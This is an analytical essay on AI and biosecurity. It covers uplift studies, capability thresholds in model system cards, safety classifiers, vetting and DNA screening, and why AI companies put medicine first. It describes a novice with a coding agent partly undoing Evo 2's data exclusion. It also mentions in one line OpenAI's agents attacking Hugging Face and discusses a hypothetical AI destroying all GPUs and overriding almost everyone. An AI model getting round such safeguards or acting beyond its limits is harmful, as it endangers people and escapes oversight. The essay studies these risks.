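In 2021 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for medicines, to speak about how people might misuse its technology. Fabio Urbina and his co-authors admitted that "the thought had never previously struck us". Their thought experiment led to what they called a computational proof that drug-discovery software could also propose highly toxic molecules. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an article from one co-author's university, King's College London, stresses that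 nobody made any of the molecules.

A list of predicted poisons is about as far from a weapon as a list of predicted drugs is from a medicine. The predictions may be wrong, as many drug predictions are. Someone would still have to make enough of the substance without poisoning themselves or attracting the police, and then find a way to use it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and trained chemists, killed 14 people in its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, but it could have killed far more if such weapons were easy to make and use.

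### How separable the powers are

For small molecules, the knowledge needed to cure is almost impossible to separate from the knowledge needed to harm. Leaving toxicity out of a drug model would lead to more patients with liver damage. But a chemical does not spread from person to person, which limits the harm from any one attack. Controlling who uses the software and who can buy the ingredients makes more sense than trying to remove the knowledge.

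Protein models have a similar problem, because the same physics shapes helpful and harmful proteins. Studying harmful ones can also lead to medicines, as when research on the venom of a Brazilian viper led to captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure. For now, the models' weaknesses limit both uses. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that AlphaFold's predicted shapes work less well than measured ones in the search for drugs, and that such models ignore conditions like acidity. Better models would help drug designers and probably attackers too. However, making a designed protein usually requires DNA that encodes it, and the company that supplies the DNA has a chance to ask questions.

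The power to cure is easier to separate from the power to harm in the case of viral vectors. Many gene therapies use a virus without its harmful genes to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. The designers need to know which cells the virus will enter and how the immune system will react, and some of that knowledge also applies to dangerous viruses. But they do not want a therapy to spread between patients, so they have little use for knowledge about what makes a virus contagious, though researchers who try to predict which animal viruses could start a pandemic do need it.

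Amodei gives an example where the line could be even clearer. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and mirror-image versions might make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down more slowly. In 2024 a group of scientists warned that a whole mirror-image bacterium might spread unchecked. Drug companies could make mirror-image molecules without building mirror-image cells, so people could forbid building the cells and keep most of the medical benefit.

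General language models are the hardest case. They learn from textbooks and papers on every subject, and their most useful skill for a biologist is helping to work out why an experiment failed. A vaccine researcher and an attacker might ask for that help in the same words.

Biosecurity researchers used to say that language models helped novices, while specialised biological models helped experts do things that nobody could do before. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that this division is breaking down. AI agents can now run specialised models for people who could not use them alone, and may increasingly help modify them or build new ones. A protein model that seems safe because only experts can operate it may therefore not stay safe.

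### How much AI helps a novice

Researchers measure the danger mainly as uplift, meaning how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with other available help. The comparison matters because a novice with a search engine can already find a lot. An early study from 2023 asked students without scientific training to test how far language models would help them plan an attack, and concluded that the models would make dangerous capabilities widely accessible. But Peppin and colleagues note that the study had no comparison group that used only the internet.

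Later studies added a comparison group. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, assigned 45 people with varied expertise to plan an attack on paper, with or without a language model. The plans made with AI did not score significantly higher. OpenAI also found no significant benefit from AI in a study of 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates. Both studies tested planning, which is probably not the hardest part of an attack.

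In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading language models of the time, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants tried to teach themselves five tasks that together served as a proxy for the laboratory work of building a virus. None of the tasks involved a dangerous virus.

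The main result was that four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). This does not show that AI was useless, because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent would succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an AI system that doubled the odds of success.

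AI seemed to help more with the easier work. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they did it about six days sooner. Combining the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison. Multiplying by 1.4 for every step of a project would also be wrong, because the same method gave an estimate of 1.3 for completing all three core tasks.

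The participants' experiences help explain the small effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The models often suggested the wrong materials, and beginners had trouble recognising the mistakes. People who used AI more did no better. The trial also weakens the hope that AI will soon let untrained people do medical research.

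The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so their tasks were easier than a real attacker's. But they used models from mid-2025. The models of late 2026 are considerably more capable, and people have become better at using them.

### Anthropic's tests of newer models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if it could replace the few world-class experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new one.

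Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, treats the model as having crossed CB-1, although the company says it is difficult to be sure. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic's own trials were small. In one, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet, and they worked only on paper.

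The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with someone skilled at using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three pairs without a specialist outscored every specialist pair on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders thought that people without AI would have needed 40 to 95 working days to produce such plans.

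With only six pairs, the non-specialists could easily have taken the top two places by luck. That would happen one time in five if they and the specialists were equally good. But Anthropic was asking whether the model could make up for missing expertise, so a tie between the groups would be almost as worrying. The exercise also shows why the two powers are hard to separate, since the planning skills that make a model useful for defending crops are among the ones that worry Anthropic.

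The company reached the same two conclusions in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that specialists did slightly better in a similar exercise, though graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. Biologists who tried the model for harmful purposes under supervision gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic kept the model below CB-2 because it rarely had new ideas, judged strategy poorly, and made mistakes that only experts were likely to notice.

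Amodei's virtual biologist would have none of those weaknesses, because he expects it to speed up medicine tenfold by inventing new methods, choosing promising projects and recognising its own errors. An AI system good enough to bring about the compressed 21st century would therefore presumably cross CB-2, unless its developers could train it to be excellent at developing drugs but mediocre at developing weapons. The commenters on Yudkowsky's argument disagreed about whether skills can be separated like this, and the question is still open.

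These are a company's judgements about its own products, and others have examined them. MCNAIR reviewed the September decision using public evidence and noted that it depends heavily on tests that need human experts. MCNAIR also reported that the newest automated test for CB-2 dates from May. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic reworded the threshold. The older wording was about helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources, which sounds easier to meet than the new standard of replacing a world-class specialist. Anthropic called the change a clarification.

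### How likely anyone is to try

Amodei is hopeful about biology, but it is also the field where he worries most about AI helping individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that the world has been fairly safe from engineered plagues because the people able to make one rarely want to. Someone with a doctorate in molecular biology usually has a career, self-discipline and a lot to lose. AI could give the ability to make a plague to an angry person who has none of these.

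Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill millions of people if they could. Among 30,000 people there would probably be none. If AI raised the number of capable people to 30 million, there would be about 30. If Amodei is right that the newly capable people would be more likely to want to do it than the trained ones, the increase would be even larger.

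Amodei said that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Hong and colleagues estimate a smaller effect for a typical laboratory task, though their interval includes a doubling. These findings may not conflict, since Anthropic's measurements cover other tasks and often involve people with more training.

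Peppin and colleagues think that public concern goes well beyond the evidence. They reviewed the published research in December 2024 and found it speculative, small in scale or short of detail about methods. They found no experiment that connected better access to information with success at the later stages of an attack, such as making and releasing a weapon, and they want researchers to study every stage. Their conclusion that existing models posed no immediate risk is now nearly two years old, and one company that makes some of the best models no longer feels able to say the same of its own. But Peppin and colleagues also think that knowledge is only part of the difficulty, and Hong and colleagues' results support this.

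The RAND researchers who ran the planning study called it exploratory and did not rule out that better models would help more. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, also at RAND, went further in 2025, arguing that safety tests underestimate the danger because much of the practical skill that supposedly protects us can be put into words. Hong and colleagues' participants still needed videos and mostly failed, which is some evidence against this argument, at least for beginners using models of that period.

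Amodei thinks the best objection, which critics seldom make, is that attackers might not be interested. A plague could kill the person who released it and would be hard to aim at particular victims, and most disturbed people lack the patience for months of laboratory work. He considers this objection too weak to rely on, because terrorists have spent years preparing attacks. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as one becomes widely possible, but that the risk over a few years is serious. Forecasts differ mostly because nobody has good data on how many people would try.

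### Ways to keep them apart

**Leaving data out.** The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on the DNA of many species, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. This makes the model less useful to vaccine designers, who are among the people who most need a model of those viruses. The omission is also a weak barrier, because anyone can download Evo 2 and change it. Righetti and colleagues describe how one of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, partly undid the protection in a weekend with the help of a coding agent. The model clearly improved on the viruses used in the exercise, but its improvement on others was not statistically significant. The team considers the danger from Evo 2 low and published the result as a warning about stronger models.

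Their alternative is to control new data. They estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train, while the decades of experiments behind the Protein Data Bank cost about $12 billion. If good data are that much harder to get than a model, it makes more sense to restrict dangerous datasets than models. They support a proposal for graded access, under which researchers would have to identify themselves and explain their purpose before using the most worrying new data on viruses. But AlphaFold exists partly because the Protein Data Bank is open to everyone, so broad restrictions could prevent similar successes.

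Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, and some add a classifier, a separate program that checks for and blocks such requests. Amodei says these classifiers account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. He worries that competitors will drop theirs to save money, and would like the law to eventually prevent this.

Classifiers that block dangerous biology questions mostly inconvenience honest researchers. Suppose people ask a model 10 million questions about biology, and 10 of them come from someone planning an attack. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the attacker's questions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would block nine or ten dangerous questions and about 100,000 legitimate ones. When the classifiers on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, detect a sensitive subject in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model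 answers instead. This is better than no answer, but thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of biology questions that trigger the switch is sometimes comically broad.

Anthropic lets approved scientists use Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions on biology through its Life Sciences Verification Program. In 2022, Urbina and his colleagues suggested a related approach, in which people would use such models through a controlled interface and could request the code and data. Vetting suits medicine fairly well, because a limited number of companies and universities develop most drugs and can easily prove who they are. It works less well for students, small laboratories and scientists in poor countries, who may wait longer or never qualify. It also lets an AI company decide who counts as a legitimate scientist.

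A vetted user can still be dangerous. Bruce Ivins, whom American investigators held responsible for the deadly letter attacks of 2001, worked in biodefence for the government and would probably have passed any check. Vetting also doesn't prevent theft. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biology abilities, for instance by stealing the model, though it does not believe states are making this a priority.

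Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check the customer. Righetti and colleagues favour this because a physical supplier is harder for an AI agent to get around than a software safeguard. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that no federal rule required American suppliers to screen orders. He cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled a test order that contained material from a dangerous flu virus. Good screening would make research somewhat slower and more expensive, mostly for scientists with legitimate reasons to work on dangerous viruses. It would also have to catch dangerous designs that resemble nothing on the list of known threats, and AI can help with that. It would not cover small molecules, which chemists make without DNA.

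Righetti and colleagues want developers and governments to use several of these measures together. If refusals stopped 80 percent of attempts and DNA screening stopped 70 percent of the rest, 6 attempts in 100 would get past both. The real figure could be higher because the most capable attackers might be good at defeating both.

Testing is the least burdensome measure, but it is still unusual. Righetti and colleagues report that developers ran biosecurity tests on fewer than 2.5 percent of the biological models they released, although more than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to run them. Testing would hinder science little, and without it nobody knows which models need the more burdensome protections.

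### Why harm could arrive before the cures

If an AI system made both cures and weapons easier to develop, the weapons would probably come first. A new drug typically needs about seven years of trials and review, and its maker has to produce it to the same standard in every batch. An attacker can skip all of this, since a weapon does not have to be pure, reliable or safe. If such a system appeared in January 2028, the first drugs it designed would reach patients around 2035, while misuse might be a concern from 2028 or 2029.

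Attackers would face obstacles too. Like drug companies, they would have to wait for cells to grow, and working in secret would make it hard to hire experts or test what they had made. A cloud laboratory that checked its customers poorly could remove some of these difficulties.

Defence is also slow. Amodei points out that a contagious disease spreads by itself, while a government has to detect it, develop a vaccine and get it to huge numbers of people. An outbreak that started with 10 cases and doubled every five days would reach about 10 million in 100 days, the target time for a vaccine under the 100 Days Mission. Thirty days earlier, it would have reached about 160,000, so early detection is very valuable. Equipment that cleans the air would help even against a new virus. Neither needs a long drug trial, so an AI developer could start with these and shorten the period when the danger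 is ahead of the benefits.

Restricting access for the first few years would also help, and might delay only a small share of the medical benefit. Suppose that AI medicine would eventually prevent 30 million deaths a year, as in the earlier examples, and that vetted organisations could produce 99 percent of this benefit on time. Keeping everyone else out for two years would delay the other 1 percent and lose about 600,000 lives. The restriction would still save lives overall if it cut the chance of an engineered pandemic that killed 20 million people by more than 3 percentage points. If vetted organisations could produce only 90 percent on time, the restriction would lose 6 million lives and would have to cut the chance by more than 30 points. Careful vetting that admitted small laboratories quickly would therefore save lives.

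## Whether job lists are chosen for safety or for legitimacy

Restricting who can use a medical AI system makes the job safer, but that is different from choosing the job because it is safe. AI companies put cures at or near the top of their lists of uses for the technology. One possible reason is safety, since people can test a drug and stop using it if it does harm. Another is legitimacy, which a use of power has when the people it affects have reason to accept it as rightful. Most people want cures, so a company that promises them may find it easier to justify building very powerful AI.

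### What the companies say

Amodei chose the subjects of *Machines of Loving Grace* for their potential to improve human life, and he thinks progress in biology would do this most "directly and unambiguously". He also wanted to give people something hopeful to rally around, because he thinks fear is not enough to motivate them.

Amodei's criteria do not include how easily people could check the work or how much damage a badly aligned system could do. The essay assumes that the AI is aligned. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes the earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. His list therefore covers what to do with AI once it is safe, and he did not offer it as advice on which job to give a system that people only partly trust.

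OpenAI gives similar reasons. In a clip played on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, Altman says the company is building tools that could one day help with some of humanity's biggest challenges, such as climate change and cancer. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, is starting with life sciences because AI has "enormous potential" to speed up medical progress and save lives, according to its board chair, Bret Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Its first three areas are Alzheimer's disease, open health data, and deadly or burdensome diseases that get too little funding.

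The foundation handles risk in a separate programme called AI Resilience, which covers children's safety, biosecurity and the testing of AI models. It is good that one organisation funds both this work and medical projects, but Taylor does not use risk to decide which medical projects come first.

Hassabis says on the same podcast that AI may one day help cure all disease. In lectures, he has said that Google DeepMind looks for scientific problems with a huge number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. These criteria help predict whether AI will succeed, but a clear measure of success also makes the work easier to check. Protein folding met all three, but curing all disease does not, because good data are scarce and researchers may wait years to find out whether a treatment worked.

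### The pressure not to slow down

Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, argues that if people believe superintelligence will cure cancer, anyone who wants to slow it down seems to be letting patients die. Harris lost his mother to cancer and understands the appeal. He recalls that around a Senate forum on AI, the hope of a cure seemed to outweigh any reason politicians had to slow down. He thinks AI companies make this promise, which he considers false, partly to avoid regulation.

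Javorsky, his guest, adds that the promise gets much of its credibility from specialised tools that already help doctors, such as programs that read mammograms. She says large companies did not develop these tools, but her examples include drug design, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, has owned the drug design company Isomorphic Labs since 2021. She also worries that waiting for a future cure takes money from patients now, and says venture funding for new biotechnology is at a ten-year low. But she does not show that AI caused this, and biotechnology shares had already fallen sharply in 2021 and 2022, before most of the AI boom.

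Harris is right about how the promise can work in a debate, whatever the speaker's motives. But even if the promise is entirely true, slowing down could still save lives, and by the earlier calculation a delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by enough. Someone who says that patients will die if AI slows down is leaving out the lives that a lower risk of extinction could save.

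OpenAI's structure strengthens the pressure. When the company reorganised in October 2025, Taylor said the nonprofit's shares would gain value as OpenAI succeeded and would fund its charitable work, DHInsights reported. The shares were worth about $130 billion at the time. A law that cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent would have cost the nonprofit about $13 billion on paper, more than half of the $25 billion it had pledged to curing diseases and AI resilience. Opponents could argue, with some truth, that such a law took money from Alzheimer's research.

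The companies' best reply is that people die of these diseases, and a debate that left out cures would understate the harm of delay. Amodei's record also counts against the idea that the promise of cures is just a way to avoid slowing down. He wrote in 2024 that AI companies could sound like propagandists when they talked about benefits, and that Anthropic would keep talking mostly about risks. He expected market forces to bring many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices could greatly change the risks. In 2026 he called for a slowdown while repeating his medical forecast, which would be odd if he meant the forecast to prevent one.

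He has personal reasons too. He has said in interviews that his father died in 2006 of an illness that became much easier to cure within a few years. But a chief executive can sincerely believe something that also helps his company raise money, so outsiders still have to check whether it is true.

### Why legitimacy could be a good reason

If the companies put medicine first simply because people want it, that would not necessarily be a bad reason. Before a drug reaches a patient, volunteers have to agree to take it, and an ethics committee, a regulator and a doctor have to approve its use. The patient or a whole country can still refuse it.

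A pivotal act gives nobody these chances. If an AI system destroyed all the world's GPUs, as in Yudkowsky's example, it would destroy the property of hospitals and of millions of people who had done nothing dangerous. Some governments would probably treat it as an act of war. The system would also have to be willing to override almost everyone, and its builders would have to trust it to stop afterwards.

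Legitimacy and safety support each other here. Anyone who can refuse an AI-designed drug might also notice something wrong with it. A company that works openly through hospitals and regulators also gives its rivals less reason to fear a surprise.

Yudkowsky would answer that public acceptance matters little if the next developer's system kills everyone. But laws and treaties might restrain developers too, and most people accept some coercion by governments. So the case for medicine as an early job must compare it with legal limits on AI, as well as show that it is more legitimate than a pivotal act. Legal limits do more for safety and may be just as acceptable.

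Medicine can involve coercion as well. Governments and employers required many people to get Covid vaccines, which was one reason for the backlash. Amodei's essay suggests that a coalition of democracies could share the benefits of AI with countries that support its strategy. A poor country that badly needed a malaria vaccine would find that offer hard to refuse.

Using cures to justify powerful AI has another problem. People may accept what a company does with a system without accepting that the company should have built it. A system that could do everything a top biologist does could also do many other things, and other governments would have to consider all of them, even if its owner used it only for medicine.

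### What surveys show

Americans are more open to AI in drug development than in most other parts of life. In a Pew Research Center survey that Kennedy, Yam and colleagues published in September 2025, 66 percent said AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines, compared with 74 percent for weather forecasting. Sixty percent wanted AI to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country. Support for AI in drug development was higher among people with postgraduate degrees (85 percent) than among those with a high school education or less (52 percent).

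People can want AI to help make medicines without wanting it at the doctor's office. SSRS polled 1,007 adults for Ohio State University's medical centre in January 2026, and 42 percent were open to AI as part of their own care, down from 52 percent in 2024. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University Poll from March 2026, described Americans as divided about AI's effect on health care and more negative about its effect on education and daily life.

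People also want to know when AI is used in their care and to have a say in it. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a June Pew survey of 3,488 adults. In it, 72 percent said it was extremely or very important for a doctor or other provider to tell them about using AI in their care. While 53 percent thought they had little or no say over its use, 63 percent wanted more. If the legitimacy of medicine depends on patients being able to refuse, these answers suggest that using AI in care could undermine it.

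The most useful survey on powerful AI is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm interviewed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, where Javorsky works. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI", which could do original research and treat patients as well as specialists, and "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best people at almost every mental task. Both mentioned benefits and risks.

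In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), curing diseases was the most popular reason to build expert-level AI, and 83 percent of respondents called it a good one. Yet 57 percent thought nobody should build such AI under current conditions, including 40 percent who wanted developers to wait until they could prove it safe and controllable, and 17 percent who never wanted it built. At least 40 percent of respondents must therefore have both called curing diseases a good reason and opposed building the technology now.

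For superhuman AI, 64 percent wanted developers to wait for proof of safety or never to build it, and 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. Only 58 percent thought "ending disease, aging, and death" was a good reason to build it, while 22 percent thought it was a bad one. The two medical questions were worded differently, so it is unclear how much of the 25-point drop comes from the stronger AI and how much from the mention of ageing and death.

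Other evidence suggests that very long lives are less popular than cures. According to HealthWorks Collective, more than half of adults in an older Pew survey said they would not have treatments to slow ageing and live to 120 or more. Two-thirds thought only wealthy people would get breakthrough treatments. Amodei's list includes a human lifespan of about 150 years, so his case probably loses public support as it becomes more ambitious.

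In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68 percent supported it, including majorities in both parties, and 25 percent opposed it. Because the question combined a pause with a ban, some supporters may have wanted only one of them.

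Similar majorities support AI in drug development (66 percent) and the bill (68 percent). These figures come from different surveys, and most people have probably not thought much about either question. But the figures give companies no good reason to claim that the public's wish for cures amounts to support for building superintelligence. In a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, only 27 percent of people trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor.

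These surveys are all American, so they cannot show that people almost everywhere want AI-developed medicine, though it would be surprising if patients in countries with fewer doctors wanted it less.

### Three tests

A company could give good reasons for its list and still have chosen it on other grounds. Three questions would help an outsider find out:

- Do the stated criteria mention risk?
- Do money, computing power and staff follow the list?
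- Would the list change if the evidence on safety did?

None of the three organisations gives safety or legitimacy as its criterion for choosing medicine. Amodei, Taylor and Hassabis all discuss the risks of AI at length, but they do not say they chose medicine because it was safer than other jobs. Amodei comes closest to giving legitimacy as a reason, since he wants progress that is unambiguously good and a future in which everyone is better off.

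Money is harder to judge. Taylor says the OpenAI Foundation expects to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. If half went to life sciences, that would be about 7 percent of the National Cancer Institute's budget, which would be substantial for a new charity. But WTOP reports that the $25 billion pledge has no time frame, so it could mean $2.5 billion a year over ten years or $500 million a year over fifty.

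Staffing is more encouraging. Jacob Trefethen, whom the foundation hired to run its medical work, had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at the funder Coefficient Giving. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the resilience programme.

The share of computing power that goes to medicine would be the most revealing measure of the companies' sincerity, but they do not publish it. A small share would not prove that they were insincere, because AI work on medicine may soon be held up by the wait for laboratory results, and extra money might do more good in laboratories, datasets and trials. The foundation's plan to create and open up health datasets is what Javorsky asks for. Its Alzheimer's programme will look for biological markers and new uses for approved drugs, both reasonable work for today's AI. This spending is sensible, but it weakens the case for building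 more powerful AI to find cures.

The last test is the hardest for Amodei to pass. He thinks biology is the most promising field for AI, and it is also where he worries most about misuse. A list that ranked jobs by safety would be unlikely to put biology first without explaining how to control that danger. By 2026, new safety concerns had changed his view of how fast to go, but not his medical goals.

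Safety evidence changed who can use Anthropic's newest models for biology. A company can reasonably keep a risky job on its list and add safeguards, but safety then determines how the company does the job and who may take part, not which job comes first.

A good way to check OpenAI's list would be to compare how its foundation divides money between cures and resilience before and after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If model safety got a larger share afterwards, that would be some evidence that the list responds to risk.

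The legitimacy explanation should be tested the same way. Most respondents in the Bryson Gillette survey opposed building superhuman AI without proof of safety, but the companies are still trying to build it. They may care about public acceptance, but they have not chosen their main project on that basis.

### Two lists compared

Putting safety first could mean choosing jobs that people can check or jobs that make later AI less dangerous, so the table separates the two. The last column covers legitimacy. Apart from the survey figures, the entries are rough judgements.

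| Job | Can people check the work and limit the damage? | Does it make later AI safer? | Would those affected accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | Yes, within days | No | Yes (74 percent want AI involved) |
| Proving theorems in a form a computer can check | Yes, almost at once | A little, through more secure software | Probably, though few people ask for it |
| Drugs for serious diseases | Mostly, but trials take years and miss rare harms | Very little | Yes (66 percent want AI involved) |
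| Detecting outbreaks | Mostly, by testing more samples | Yes, against engineered diseases | Probably, if it protects privacy |
| Designing vaccines | Mostly, but some of the skills could help an attacker | Yes, against engineered diseases | Many would, but a large minority distrust vaccines |
| Extending life far beyond today's limits | Barely, since harms could take decades to appear | No | Divided |
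| Alignment research | Only in part | Yes | Probably, though few people know about it |
| Checking that developers obey limits on AI | Mostly, if inspectors can confirm the findings | Yes | Probably (68 percent support a pause and ban) |
| Governing a country | No | Unclear | No (60 percent want AI to have no role) |
| Destroying the world's GPUs | No, because there is only one attempt | Yes, if it works | No |

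Drugs for serious diseases come near the top of a list based on legitimacy, around the middle of one based on ease of checking, and close to the bottom of one based on making later AI safer. A company that cared only about ease of checking would start with mathematics and weather forecasts. One that mainly wanted to make later AI safer would start with alignment research, inspections and outbreak detection.

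Where drugs rank also depends on how much of the work the AI does. A system that only designs small molecules does much better in the first column than one that runs a whole research programme. Patients might not notice the difference, so a legitimacy list could easily treat the two as the same job.

Legitimacy does not fully explain the companies' lists either. Amodei's list includes governance and much longer lives, which the surveys suggest the public is doubtful about or opposes. He seems to have chosen what he thinks would do the most good.

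A list's legitimacy also depends on who writes it. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents favoured international scientific organisations and government regulators, and companies came fourth. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote in 2024 that it was dangerous to view companies as "unilaterally shaping the world", and suggested that a group of experts from different fields should write a better version of his essay. A group that also included patients, regulators and safety researchers would have a stronger claim to speak for the people affected, and could consider risk from the start. Outbreak detection would be a good candidate to top its list, because it does fairly well in every column.
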